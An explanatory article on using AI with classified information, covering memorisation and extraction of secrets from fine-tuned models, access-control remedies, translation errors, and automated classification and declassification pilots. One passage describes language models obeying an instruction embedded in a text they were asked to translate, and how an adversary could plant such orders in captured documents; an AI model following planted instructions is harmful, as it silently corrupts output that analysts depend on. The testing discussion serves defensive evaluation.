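With retrieval, secrets stay in files that an agency can label, move and delete. An agency can also train a model on its secrets, usually by fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a smaller set of specialised documents. A fine-tuned model picks up the agency's vocabulary and habits and needs less background in each prompt. But its weights carry no labels, so it can't look up which compartment a fact came from.

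In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon planned to have AI models trained on classified data. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the department wanted to train copies of the models in a secure data centre approved for classified projects. Such models could give better answers about situations that resemble undisclosed past operations. The news drew immediate criticism, according to German. It isn't publicly known whether this training has begun.

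A secure data centre would help keep the secrets from outsiders, and even from the company that made the model, but it wouldn't settle which soldiers and analysts may use the finished model. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the problem "kind of a Catch-22". "Feed it enough, it knows too much", she told German, but with too little the model can't do its job.

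How much such a model would give away depends on how much it memorises. Testers usually measure this by giving the model the openings of passages from its training data and counting how often it continues them word for word. They can also plant an invented string, such as a fake password, in the training data and see whether the model reproduces it. The model couldn't have guessed the string, so if it reproduces it, it must have memorised it. In membership inference, testers try to determine whether a particular document was in the training data, a fact that could itself be secret.

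Testing a model only once can badly understate the risk that it will reveal a secret passage. Suppose the model gives each of the next 50 pieces of the passage a probability of 0.9. The chance that it writes all 50 correctly is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a tester who asks once will almost certainly not see the whole passage. But if the software samples its answers at those probabilities, an insider who asks 1,000 times has a better than 99% chance of getting the whole passage at least once.

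Bhatt and colleagues conclude from earlier extraction studies that memorisation increases with model size and the amount of training data, so the most capable models may be the most likely to reproduce a secret. They also warn that a model can reveal a confidential policy in different words, which a test for exact copies would miss. This can happen without an attack, when an employee asks for help with an ordinary letter.

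Liu and colleagues measured the difference between blocking copied text and protecting the facts in it, using Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The secrets were in retrieved documents rather than in the model's weights, but the lesson about testing applies to both. A filter against short copied sequences eliminated longer verbatim copies, but an attacker who could adapt three questions to the model's answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Only 21 of the 118 papers in the survey used disclosure or reconstruction of the protected content as their main measure.

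A test that recovers little text from embeddings may only show that the attack was weak. In an experiment with clinical notes that Liu and colleagues describe, a standard tool recovered almost nothing even from unprotected embeddings, because it handled medical language poorly. An agency that ran the same tool on cables full of codenames and abbreviations could easily conclude that its system was safe when a better tool would recover the text.

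Removing a secret from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file. Each training step slightly changes a vast number of weights, and every later step builds on those changes. No group of weights contains only the secret passage, so an engineer can't cut it out without affecting the model's other abilities. The reliable method is to go back to a copy of the model saved before it saw the passage and repeat the training without it. For a large model, doing this every time someone found a misfiled cable would be impractical.

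Developers can instead train the model further to stop it from producing the passage, but the model may only learn to refuse obvious questions, and an indirect question may still bring the fact out. Liu and colleagues therefore don't count a method as removal if its developers measured only how often the model refused. Testers can report that their prompts didn't draw out the passage, but they can't prove that it is gone.

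Under the combining rule, one Top Secret cable in the training data of a Secret-level model makes the whole model Top Secret. The spill then extends to every server that holds a copy of the model, and may extend to every file the model has written since.

### What each remedy costs

Bhatt and colleagues apply the combining rule to training: a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are authorised to read every document in its training data. Any memorised text the model repeats is then text its users were already allowed to read. This is the strongest answer to the problem because the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model behaves.

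Each model can learn only from documents that all its users may read, so adding users can reduce what it learns from. Suppose Ana may read four documents, Ben three of them, and Carla only one of those three. A model for all three people can learn from one document, a model for Ana and Ben from three, and a model for Ana alone from all four. The paper suggests choosing the model with the most permitted pairs of user and document. The counts here are 3, 6 and 4, so the choice would be the model for Ana and Ben.

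Finding the best group in a large organisation takes too much computing to be practical, so Microsoft's Copilot Tuning product instead treats each existing access list as a possible audience. For each list, it gathers the documents that everyone on it may read, then adds to the audience anyone else who may read all of them.

Eight compartments have 255 possible combinations, and training and updating a separate model for each would be far too expensive. An agency would instead build a few models for the combinations that many people hold. Even then, an analyst who left one compartment would lose access to the whole model.

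Filtering before retrieval is cheaper because one model, trained without classified information, can serve everybody. An official can withdraw a document or a person's access the same day. However, this approach requires maintaining labels and duplicating some storage, and answers omit whatever the user is not allowed to see. An analyst may therefore miss a connection between two compartments, but need-to-know carried that risk long before AI.

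A third approach is to put everything in a model's prompt and train it to tell each person only what they are permitted to know. In *Contextual Candour* (2026), the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-14B had a leakage rate of 46.52% on one benchmark when it was given only instructions about who could know what. Having the model check its own answers reduced the rate to 33.81%, and having OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.1 check them reduced it to 10.42%. Training Qwen for the task reduced it the most, to 6.28%.

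That is a large improvement, and GPT-5.1 also followed the written instructions much better than Qwen, so today's models probably leak less. But 6% is far too high a leak rate for informants' names, and even a rate a hundred times lower would eventually expose some if thousands of analysts used the system daily. Roles also change, and *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) left open how to add or alter them after training without retraining from scratch. This kind of training is a useful backup behind a filter, especially against accidental disclosure, but it can't give the guarantee that Bell and LaPadula demanded.

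Differential privacy does come with a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. Formally, let M be the training procedure and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. For any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about whether the record was there. At ε = 0.1, including the record can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. But a secret operation seldom appears in only one record. If 50 cables describe it, the bound for all of them together is e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148, which is too loose to guarantee much protection.

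Protecting the whole group requires so much more noise that, in Bhatt and colleagues' judgment, a fine-tuned model would be too poor to use. Liu and colleagues describe a similar limit in a system that added noise while the model was writing. Its word predictions broke down at very strict settings (ε between 0.01 and 0.05). Differential privacy suits data such as thousands of medical files, where each person contributes one record and the model needs only the general pattern. It is less suited to intelligence work, which often depends on the single unusual report that the noise is meant to hide.

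For most secret material, filtering before retrieval is better than training a model on it, with a separate store for each of the most sensitive compartments. Training makes sense when all of the model's users are already allowed to read everything in the training data. For example, a Secret-level network could reasonably have a model trained on maintenance manuals that all its users can open, while informants' reports stay in a store where the agency can restrict access.

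## Translating classified documents with AI

An analyst who can't read Persian and uses AI to translate an intercepted letter faces two risks. The translation service may expose the letter to outsiders, and the English may not mean what the Persian means. These risks need separate remedies, because running the software on a Top Secret network can protect the letter but doesn't prevent translation errors, such as leaving out the word "not".

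### How a translation website exposed documents

The best-known exposure, in 2017, involved Translate.com, which offered free translation using Microsoft's software. That September, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported a leak discovered by employees of Statoil, the state-run oil company. Anyone could use Google to find text that people had typed into the site, according to Slator, which covers the translation industry. ArnoldIT's *Privacy Is Lost in Translation* (2017) lists dismissal letters, contracts and plans for job cuts among the documents. The Oslo Stock Exchange responded by blocking its employees' access to Translate.com and Google Translate.

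Translate.com explained that it had made customers' texts public so that volunteers could use them to improve its software. Search engines then indexed some of the pages, so the texts leaked without anyone hacking the site. According to Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools*, the company pointed out that a note on its homepage had told users their translations would go to "our community". It offered to remove a page if someone sent in the link, which helped only people who knew their text had leaked.

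Translating with AI carries an extra risk of exposure because someone who can't read a document can't judge how sensitive it is before pasting it into the tool. Entering one classified sentence into a public translation site is a spill, meaning a transfer of classified information to an unauthorized system, even if the site stores nothing. Many public chatbots do store what users enter.

Canada's government has its own AI translator, GCTranslate, but MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports many errors in the tool's first six months.

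### Negation, names and missing sentences

*Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), which covers the use of language models to check translations, concentrates on errors with serious consequences. These include wrong names, numbers or dates, reversed negation, and safety warnings that the translation adds, drops or garbles. One of its prompts tells the checking model to report no error when it is uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but an agency about to act on a translated intercept should want the model to report possible errors even when it is uncertain.

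Dropping a "not" in translation can turn a denial into a confession, but current models rarely drop it in simple sentences. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models on short sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Chinese looked worst at first, but in one set of 600 translations from Chinese, at most five lost the negation. Another 44 lacked the expected "not" but expressed the negation another way, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

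The models did slightly worse on negated sentences than on positive ones in a test set of longer, more natural sentences. That set left out verbs such as "think" and "believe", which make it harder to tell what is being negated. Intercepted conversations often contain sentences like "I don't think he won't come", so they are probably harder to translate than the test set.

A translation can also get every word roughly right but confuse who does what to whom. *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) gives an example from Buddhist scripture in Pali, an ancient Indian language. The daughters of the demon Māra promise him that they will tie up the Buddha and bring him under their father's power. One model translated their promise to Māra as "we will bind you". In an intercepted message about a kidnapping, the same mistake would make the kidnapper's accomplice appear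 to be the victim.

Metzger and colleagues had four leading models translate 1,700 Pali passages in May 2026. Software compared each result with three published human translations, and a panel of three other models judged the 1,203 results that differed most. The panel found 169 major errors, meaning ones that would mislead a reader about the passage's meaning:

| Model | Major errors found | Share of the 1,700 passages |
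|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 1.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 116 | 6.8% |

These are minimum rates, since the panel didn't judge the other translations. One of the researchers checked 200 of the less unusual ones by hand and found major errors in three. Pali scripture differs greatly from a militia's text messages, but both are full of specialised terms and unstated context.

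The most common major error was missing text, with 52 cases, but Grok 4.3 made 48 of them. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) observed that language models often leave out significant content once the input exceeds about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. An agency can reduce omissions by translating a long report in sections. It can also use software to pair each source sentence with its translation and flag any sentence without a match, as *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) does. The same check catches invented sentences.

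Names cause more trouble than numbers. Arabic has no capital letters, and many Arabic names are also ordinary words (Amal means "hope"). In *LQM* (Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked the errors that six models made when translating television dialogue between English and Arabic dialects. Of the 6,113 errors, 572 involved names, 357 were omissions, and only one was a wrongly formatted number. In the Pali study, five of the 169 errors involved numbers or lists. Software can also compare the digits in two texts automatically, but it can't easily tell whether "Amal" is a person's name or the word for "hope".

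### Idioms, threats and planted instructions

A mistranslated idiom can make a document appear to mention someone who doesn't exist. A Greek speaker who has just missed a deadline might say "Klaf' ta Charalambe", literally "cry, Charalambos", to mean that everything has gone wrong. Google Translate produced "Claf' the Charalambe", which could lead an analyst to spend time looking for Charalambos.

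The example comes from *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,456 difficult texts, images and recordings in 109 languages. In another example, a Korean shopkeeper politely addresses an elderly customer as "grandmother". Most models translated this literally, which would add a false family tie to a chart of somebody's contacts.

Tone is just as easy to lose. In one recording, a German speaker says sarcastically that somebody has done a great job, and two of the three model translations that Zouhar and colleagues quote turn this into praise. A translator can also report a bitter joke between friends as a threat. Magdy and colleagues counted 104 cases in which the translation changed what the speaker was doing, for example by turning a request into a statement.

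Language models may also follow instructions in the text they are translating, a weakness that older translation software mostly lacked. One English text in the collection began with a bracketed note that the target language should be Japanese. The task was to translate everything into French, including the note, but most language models followed the note and wrote Japanese. Google Translate gave the correct French. An adversary who expects a document to be captured could hide a less obvious instruction in it, such as an order to skip the next paragraph.

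### Invented speech

Phone calls need transcribing before software can translate them, which adds another source of error. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its widely used transcription model, can make up text, including racial commentary and violent rhetoric, according to an Associated Press investigation in The Durango Herald.

Like a chatbot, Whisper chooses likely words, but it also takes the sound into account. During silence or heavy static, the audio gives it little information, so it may add whatever words usually come next. A translator then turns the invented sentence into good English, and a summary may quote it. After that, people can tell that nobody spoke only by checking the recording. Whisper dates from 2022 and newer systems may invent less, but someone still has to listen to the call before anyone acts on it.

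The Israeli military already uses AI to transcribe and translate phone calls and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, an intelligence officer told the AP in a report published by Fortune (2025). The AP found heavy use of OpenAI's models but couldn't determine which ones.

### Less common languages

A model that translates French well may be useless for a language with little text online. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared results for two West African languages. Human raters gave the best Hausa translations 4.46 out of 5 and the best Fongbe translations 2.20, well below the study's threshold of 3.0 for acceptable quality. The models were small or fairly old, so current models probably score higher, but success in one language still does not guarantee success in a neighbouring one.

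Translation quality also varies by dialect. The best model in Magdy and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79 out of 100 when translating Palestinian Arabic into English but 64 for Mauritanian Arabic. An agency testing a tool on Arabic therefore needs to know which dialect its targets speak.

The best tool also depends on the language. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that Google's dedicated translation software scored highest for most of the languages tested. Language models were generally less competitive in languages with little training data, and some systems had almost no success translating into Dinka, a language of South Sudan. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.9% of the hardest examples in Zouhar and colleagues' collection, which mostly depend on context, while Google Translate passed only 1.6%. An agency may therefore want dedicated software for Dinka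 and a language model for Greek slang.

Zouhar and colleagues accepted an example only if most of the models they tried had failed it, so these percentages are more useful for comparing models than for judging everyday quality. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, passed 13.7%. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to keep documents secret may therefore be giving up accuracy.

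### How a good average hides a critical error

Translation tests usually report an average, which is the wrong figure for deciding whether to trust a particular document. Magdy and colleagues' scoring formula shows why. A minor error costs 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. If L is the number of words, the score is:

Score = 100 × (1 − total error points / L), with a minimum of 0

Suppose a 500-word translation is perfect except that it names the wrong man as the bomb-maker. It loses 25 points over 500 words and scores 95 out of 100. Another translation of the same length with 25 small style errors also scores 95. An editor could fix one wrong name much more easily than 25 awkward phrases, but only if the editor knew the name was wrong. For police planning a raid, the wrong name is far more serious than awkward phrasing because it could lead them to target the wrong man.

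Automatic judges can miss the critical error in a translation. Zouhar and colleagues asked six language models to score translations of the study's hardest examples without telling them what to look for. All six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations a higher average score than the human ones, even though Gemini had failed more than half of the examples. Five of the six also ranked their own translations more favourably than the other judges did, so a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own work.

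Long documents multiply even a very small risk. At one critical error per 1,000 sentences, the chance that a 500-sentence document contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%

This assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often cluster, for instance where a speaker changes dialect, so fewer documents would contain errors but some would contain several. The assumed rate isn't pessimistic. At GPT-5.5's minimum major-error rate in the Pali study, a 100-passage document would have about a 41% chance of containing at least one major error.

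### Why an English reader can't see the error

An analyst who can't read Persian can't tell whether a translation should say "the convoy will stop at the bridge" or "the convoy will not stop at the bridge," because both are equally good English. *M²PO* (2025) points out that fluent writing can hide missing as well as invented content. The analyst may notice that a translation contradicts another report, but the most valuable intelligence is often a report that nothing else confirms.

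Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 after a machine translation error. He had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Police arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him soon afterwards, a spokeswoman confirmed to The Times of Israel. According to a Haaretz report quoted by Language Log, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Arab News notes that police confirmed only the mistaken arrest and the release.

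The officers mistakenly treated the Hebrew as the man's own words, which is just as easy to do with a better translator. The software is now outdated, and a current model would be very unlikely to mistranslate "good morning". More recently, an Israeli intelligence officer told the AP about targeting mistakes that relied on faulty machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, according to the AP text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

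### What translating back reveals

A common way to check a translation is to translate it back into the original language and compare the two versions. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, rank models by translating an English passage into other languages and back, then looking for changes in meaning. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on widely used languages but below 50 on languages with little training data. A person should review the translation if the score is below 80.

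Back-translation suits someone who starts with English, such as an officer preparing a leaflet in Dari. It is much less useful to the analyst with the Persian letter, because translating the English back produces more Persian, which the analyst can't read. Software can compare the two Persian texts and may detect a missing sentence or a changed date, but a mismatch doesn't show which translation went wrong.

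A translation can also be misleading even when translating it back reproduces the original text. If the Korean word for "grandmother", used for a customer, becomes "grandma" in English, translating it back will probably restore the Korean word, but the English reader will still think the customer is a relative. Back-translation can miss literal translations of idioms for the same reason.

Translating the letter with two different models is often more useful, because the analyst can read both results. In the Pali study, the panel found a major error in at least one model's translation of 150 passages, and for 132 of those it found major errors in only one model's translation. The panel hadn't judged every model's version of those passages, so models may have made errors on the same passage more often than these figures suggest. Where the two English versions disagree about who did something,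 when, or whether it happened, the analyst knows which sentence to show a linguist. Agreement between the versions is weaker evidence, because there are some idioms that nearly every model gets wrong.

### Machines sort, linguists verify

The case for machine translation is that most foreign text would otherwise go unread. Suppose an agency seizes a hard drive containing two million words. A professional who translates 2,500 words a day would need 800 working days. Zouhar and colleagues report that public models cost about 20 cents per 1,000 short texts, and at that price a machine could translate the drive for around $20. A secure system would cost more, but the shortage of qualified linguists is usually a bigger constraint than money. Very few people know the right language and dialect and also have a clearance and access to the right compartments.

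The sensible arrangement is to let machines translate and rank everything, then have linguists read the most promising items in the original. Suppose 100 of 100,000 intercepted messages matter, and the linguists can read only 2,000. If they picked messages at random, they would find about two of the important ones. If software chose the 2,000 and included 90 of the important ones, the linguists could find all 90. Refusing to use the software because it makes mistakes would mean missing about 88 important messages that they could have found.

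A linguist should still check the original before anyone acts on a translation. For a recorded call, that means listening to the audio as well as reading the transcript. The linguist should also check the surrounding conversation, since a joke may not be obvious from one sentence. Any report should state whether a machine or a linguist translated each quotation. A former senior official said in an article carried by the NZ Herald that reports to Israel's senior military leaders didn't indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or AI, which made findings hard to evaluate.

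The ten missed messages are a harder problem because no linguist will see them. Reading a random 500 of the 98,000 rejected messages would turn up at least one of the ten only about 5% of the time. The sorter is also likely to miss some kinds of messages more than others. The NZ Herald reports that an internal audit found some of the Israeli military's AI systems for Arabic failed to understand key slang. A sorter with that fault could miss one group's messages every time while sorting everyone else's well.

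Linguists can look for such gaps more efficiently by sampling the dialects and groups where the software is weakest. They can also plant messages whose importance they already know and see whether the sorter selects them. Zouhar and colleagues found that models sometimes refuse text they treat as harmful. Intelligence agencies want to read that kind of text, so any message a model refuses to translate should go straight to a linguist.

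Linguists can then use what they learn to improve the next round of sorting. When Zouhar and colleagues gave models the specific points that a correct translation had to satisfy, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some of those instructions practically contained the answer, so the gain on new messages would be smaller. When the models had to identify the difficult points themselves, the pass rate was only 13%. A linguist who discovers that a smuggling ring uses "melons" to mean grenades should add that meaning to the model's instructions and run the rejected messages through again.

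## Writing, marking and declassifying documents with AI

Once a linguist has checked a translated letter, an analyst writes a report on it and somebody marks each paragraph with its level of secrecy. Decades later, somebody else decides whether the public may read the report. Language models can help with all of this work. Some marking decisions depend on judging what an enemy could do with a sentence, although marking looks like the most clerical of these tasks.

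### Who decides what is secret

Original classification is the first decision to make information secret. Under the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, an executive order from 2009, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority may make that decision. The information must fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

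Most people who mark documents do derivative classification, which means marking a new document according to the classification of its sources. An analyst who summarises a Secret cable needs no special authority but has to carry the cable's markings forward. If there are several sources, the analyst lists them all and keeps the longest period of secrecy. Analysts can also take markings from a classification guide. *Subpart B—Classification* in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulations, requires a guide to list precisely what needs protecting, at what level and for how long. A guide for a new submarine might make the top speed Secret and leave the length unclassified.

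Each portion of a document, usually a paragraph, gets its own marking, so that a reader can see which parts are safe to quote elsewhere. The marking on the cover follows the highest-marked portion, as eCFR explains. These tasks require quite different things of software:

| Task | What the rules require | What software has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Original classification | An official who can describe the damage | What an adversary already knows and could do with the information |
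| Derivative classification | Markings carried over from sources or a guide | Which source or guide entry each statement came from, even after rewording |
| Portion marking | A level for every portion | Which paragraph each secret detail ended up in |
| Declassification review | Release after 25 years unless an exemption applies | Whether disclosure would still do harm today |

One wrongly marked paragraph can change the marking on a report's cover, so even a low error rate can misclassify many reports. If software wrongly marked 1% of unclassified paragraphs as Secret, and the errors were independent, about a third of wholly unclassified 40-paragraph reports would be marked Secret (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). The executive order requires every derivative marking to identify the person who applied it, so an employee is still responsible for a marking that software proposed.

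### Recognising a topic and judging harm

Machine learning can identify which subjects officials tend to classify. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) applied it to nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s and found that officials were more likely to classify cables about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications.

That helps with sorting, but a document's topic is a poor guide to the harm its release could do. A press release about last week's air strike reveals nothing secret, even though it is about a military operation. An order for 60 cold-weather sleeping bags, for delivery to a desert base by Friday, looks routine but could reveal where a unit is going next.

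A model can't learn much about harm from old records either. The regulations don't require officials to write down the expected damage when they classify something, only to be able to do so if somebody challenges the decision. Many of the records therefore contain decisions without the reasons for them. A model trained on them will also copy officials' mistakes, so if they habitually marked too much as Secret, the model will too.

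In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton tested how well models could assign classification levels to declassified documents. DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020, identified just over 70% of the Top Secret documents and gave the rest a lower level. If a scanned page still has "TOP SECRET" stamped on it, a model can score well on such tests by reading the stamp. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest letting models look up official classification guidance.

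Current models are far more capable than DeBERTa. They can read a whole classification guide and match a reworded sentence to the right entry, so derivative classification suits them fairly well. Original classification is harder, and a better model won't entirely solve the problem. Whether a detail would help an enemy depends partly on what the enemy already knows, and the evidence for that may be in a compartment more secret than the document. Without access to that compartment, both a model and an official can only guess, though the official can telephone someone who has access.

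### The Pentagon's ACME pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small-scale deployment of automated classification within six months, according to a memo that DefenseScoop reviewed. The pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a suite of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions.

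That wording could describe either a searchable catalogue of decisions officials have made or a system that makes the decisions itself. The catalogue would be a clear improvement, since hundreds of officials hold the authority and, according to the Air Force, their old software leaves them with outdated documents and high error rates. A system that makes the decisions itself would conflict with the executive order. The Pentagon didn't immediately tell DefenseScoop which AI models the pilot would use.

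ACME may also be less finished than the memo implies. On August 28, little more than five weeks before the memo, the Air Force asked companies how they might build such a system and gave them one week to reply, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. By November 24, the department was rolling the system out, according to the headline of Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026), but a small-scale rollout could mean a handful of offices.

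The Air Force's notice to companies put the backlog of paper records at roughly 140 million pages. Jeffery Charlston, head of the State Department's review programme, wrote in Perspectives on History (2023) that its reviewers could process at most eight million pages a year. At that pace, reviewing the backlog would take more than 17 years.

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human misclassification and stop information from getting stuck in one office. If a document is marked too high, allies in a military coalition may not receive information they need. But Wallin warned that AI could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an adversary might steal newly shared information from an ally with weaker cybersecurity. He also questioned the pilot's short timetable.

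Wallin added that the vast majority of information probably isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. That is a good reason to automate, but the department will need to test the tool separately on the few documents where a mistake would matter.

### The State Department's declassification pilot

The State Department has published more results than most agencies. In October 2022 it began a pilot to sort diplomatic cables that were approaching the 25-year deadline for automatic declassification. Cables suited the pilot because they share a format and have always been digital. The system cost about $400,000, according to Federal News Network. It predates the department's use of chatbots for such work and only sorts cables.

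Data scientists trained the model on decisions reviewers made in 2020 and 2021 about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model scores each new cable between 0 and 1. A low score means the cable resembles those reviewers declassified, and a high score means it resembles those they kept secret. In an example from *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), the software recommends releasing cables that score below 0.10 and keeping those above 0.90 secret, and people review the rest.

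The team then tested the model on more than 78,000 cables from 1997 that people had already reviewed. Officials quoted various overall agreement rates, including "around 96%" in Government Executive (2023) and 97% to 99% in FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning to revolutionize records management*. Charlston gave more informative figures for each type of decision. The model was right 99.29% of the time when it chose to release a cable and 81.43% when it chose to keep one secret.

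The first live run covered 121,536 cables from 1998. Because events and sensitivities change, reviewers first marked a sample by hand and the data scientists retrained the model on it. The software then took 20 minutes to do what Charlston called a year's labour. It recommended releasing 72,891 cables and keeping 1,427 secret, but couldn't sort the other 47,218 into either group. Some of these were ambiguous even to experts, and others were hard for the model to sort because they contained another agency's secrets.

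Reviewers checked the recommendations twice, and the team retrained the model in between:

| Model's recommendation | First check: cables and agreement | Second check: cables and agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,587 cables, 99.9% | 2,037 cables, 99.5% |
| Keep secret | 1,427 cables, 86.9% | 405 cables, 58.1% |

Stehle and colleagues blame the 58.1% on reviewers who misread the declassification guidance, and write that the problem went away after the department reinforced the policy. If so, the software usefully exposed a human mistake. But the case also shows that agreement rates measure only whether a model and a reviewer match, and both can be wrong.

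The department kept only about 2% of the 1998 cables secret, so a program that released everything would have matched about 98% of the final decisions. The number of sensitive cables released is therefore a more useful measure than overall agreement. The department accepted the model's decision on about 80% of the cables, or roughly 97,000. If reviewers had checked all of them and disagreed at the rates in the table, they would have objected to between about 100 and 490 releases. That is a tiny share of 97,000 but not small compared with the roughly 2,400 cables the department kept secret, though some of the objections might have been trivial.

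The results were good enough for the US Department of State to continue. By June 2024, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), AI had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the number that people needed to review by 80%. The department had started publishing cables declassified with the model's help and was trying the method on other files. People still check a random sample of the releases and every cable that the model marks to be kept secret or leaves undecided.

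### Releasing too much or too little

Where to put the cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a document still needs protection, L the harm of wrongly releasing it and W the harm of needlessly withholding it. Release does less expected harm when:

p × L < (1 − p) × W, or equivalently p < W / (L + W)

Setting the cut-off at 0.10 means treating a wrongful release as nine times as harmful as needless secrecy. If it were 999 times as harmful, the cut-off would be 0.001 and people would have to review many more documents. These figures hold only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities, which testers have to confirm. One cut-off shouldn't cover every document, because some releases do far more harm than others. A leaked informant's name can get someone killed, while an old negotiating position on fish quotas might only cause embarrassment.

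Under the executive order, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about whether to do so, and should choose the lower level if there is doubt about the level. But employees usually have an incentive to mark documents too high, because a leak is much more likely to end their career than an over-marked paragraph is.

If the Pentagon wrongly released 0.1% of its 140 million pages, that would be 140,000 pages. At the 0.5% rate of disagreement in the State Department's second check, it would be 700,000. The rate for old paper could easily be higher, since scanning introduces errors that digital cables don't have.

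Spot checks can't rule out such numbers. If reviewers examined 3,000 released pages at random and found no mistakes, they could be fairly confident that the error rate was below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). But a rate slightly below 0.1% could still mean more than 100,000 bad pages.

Agencies can't realistically review everything by hand. Charlston expected the yearly number of cables to grow from just over 100,000 to more than 650,000 by 2030. Barack Obama's presidential library holds 250 terabytes of records, or about 1.6 billion pages at Charlston's conversion rate, which the State Department's reviewers would need 200 years to read. An agency can start by using the model on records where a mistake would do little damage, such as old trade correspondence. People should still read the files that name informants or describe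 weapon designs.

### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

Aggregation happens when items that are harmless separately reveal a secret together. For example, a small airfield might order meals for 60 extra people from March 12. A building permit might show that workers have widened its hangar doors to 30 metres, and the airfield might advertise for mechanics to work on a drone with a 28-metre wingspan. Together, these facts suggest that a drone unit of about 60 people will arrive on March 12.

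The executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals a new connection that meets the usual standard of harm. The rule for labelling retrieved answers misses this case, because it labels an answer drawn from three unclassified sources as unclassified.

Spies pieced facts together long before computers existed, but slowly. Among 1,000 facts there are about 166 million possible groups of three, far too many for an analyst to go through. Asked what is happening at the airfield in March, a model with a search tool can find the three relevant documents without trying every combination and write the conclusion in seconds. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, made the same point in 2024 about the speed of these models and the amount of information they can reach. He said in DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing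 ‘classification guide’ for large language models* that combining scraps of operational information could show where a unit would be and when.

If the airfield answer should be marked Secret and the model wrote it on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, the result is a spill, even though nobody pasted in anything secret. The employee may not recognise the problem, although DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security* training warns that unclassified information can become classified when aggregated.

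If a classification guide already makes deployment dates Secret, the employee can apply that marking. If the combination reveals something that no guide covers, the regulations require an original classification authority to decide. A useful safeguard would be software that stops for a review whenever an answer links a military unit to a place and a future date. It would produce many false alarms and still miss other kinds of secrets.

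Lugo also pointed out that a model's deduction may be false. The drones might belong to a weather service, for example. Someone with access to the real plans could check, but the employee would learn something about those plans from a reply of "that's wrong" or "delete that immediately."

The problem grows as a system takes in more documents. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024) warn in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?* that a model may learn so much that officials have to raise its classification level, and its intended users lose access. They recommend separate, smaller systems with fewer users.

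Declassification has the same weakness. The State Department's model scores each cable separately, so the score can't show what the cable would reveal when combined with others that are already public. Wallin warned that faster declassification could make it easier for adversaries to piece released documents together. Before releasing a batch, reviewers could have a second model search the public record for documents that would reveal secrets when combined with the batch.

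### Invented facts and sources in drafts

A language model can also put things in a draft that no source contains. References are especially easy to invent because they follow a pattern. Given an academic's name and a year, a model can produce a title that sounds right whether or not the book exists. Searching for the title will show whether the book is real, but somebody has to read the cited page to check that it supports the claim.

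A model's error rate depends heavily on how often it declines to answer. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, without web search. The models got about the same share right (24% and 22%), but o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Both models are now out of date, and a drafting tool that can look things up should do much better, so these figures can't predict the number of errors in a report written today. An agency should measure errors on its own kind of documents and count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers.

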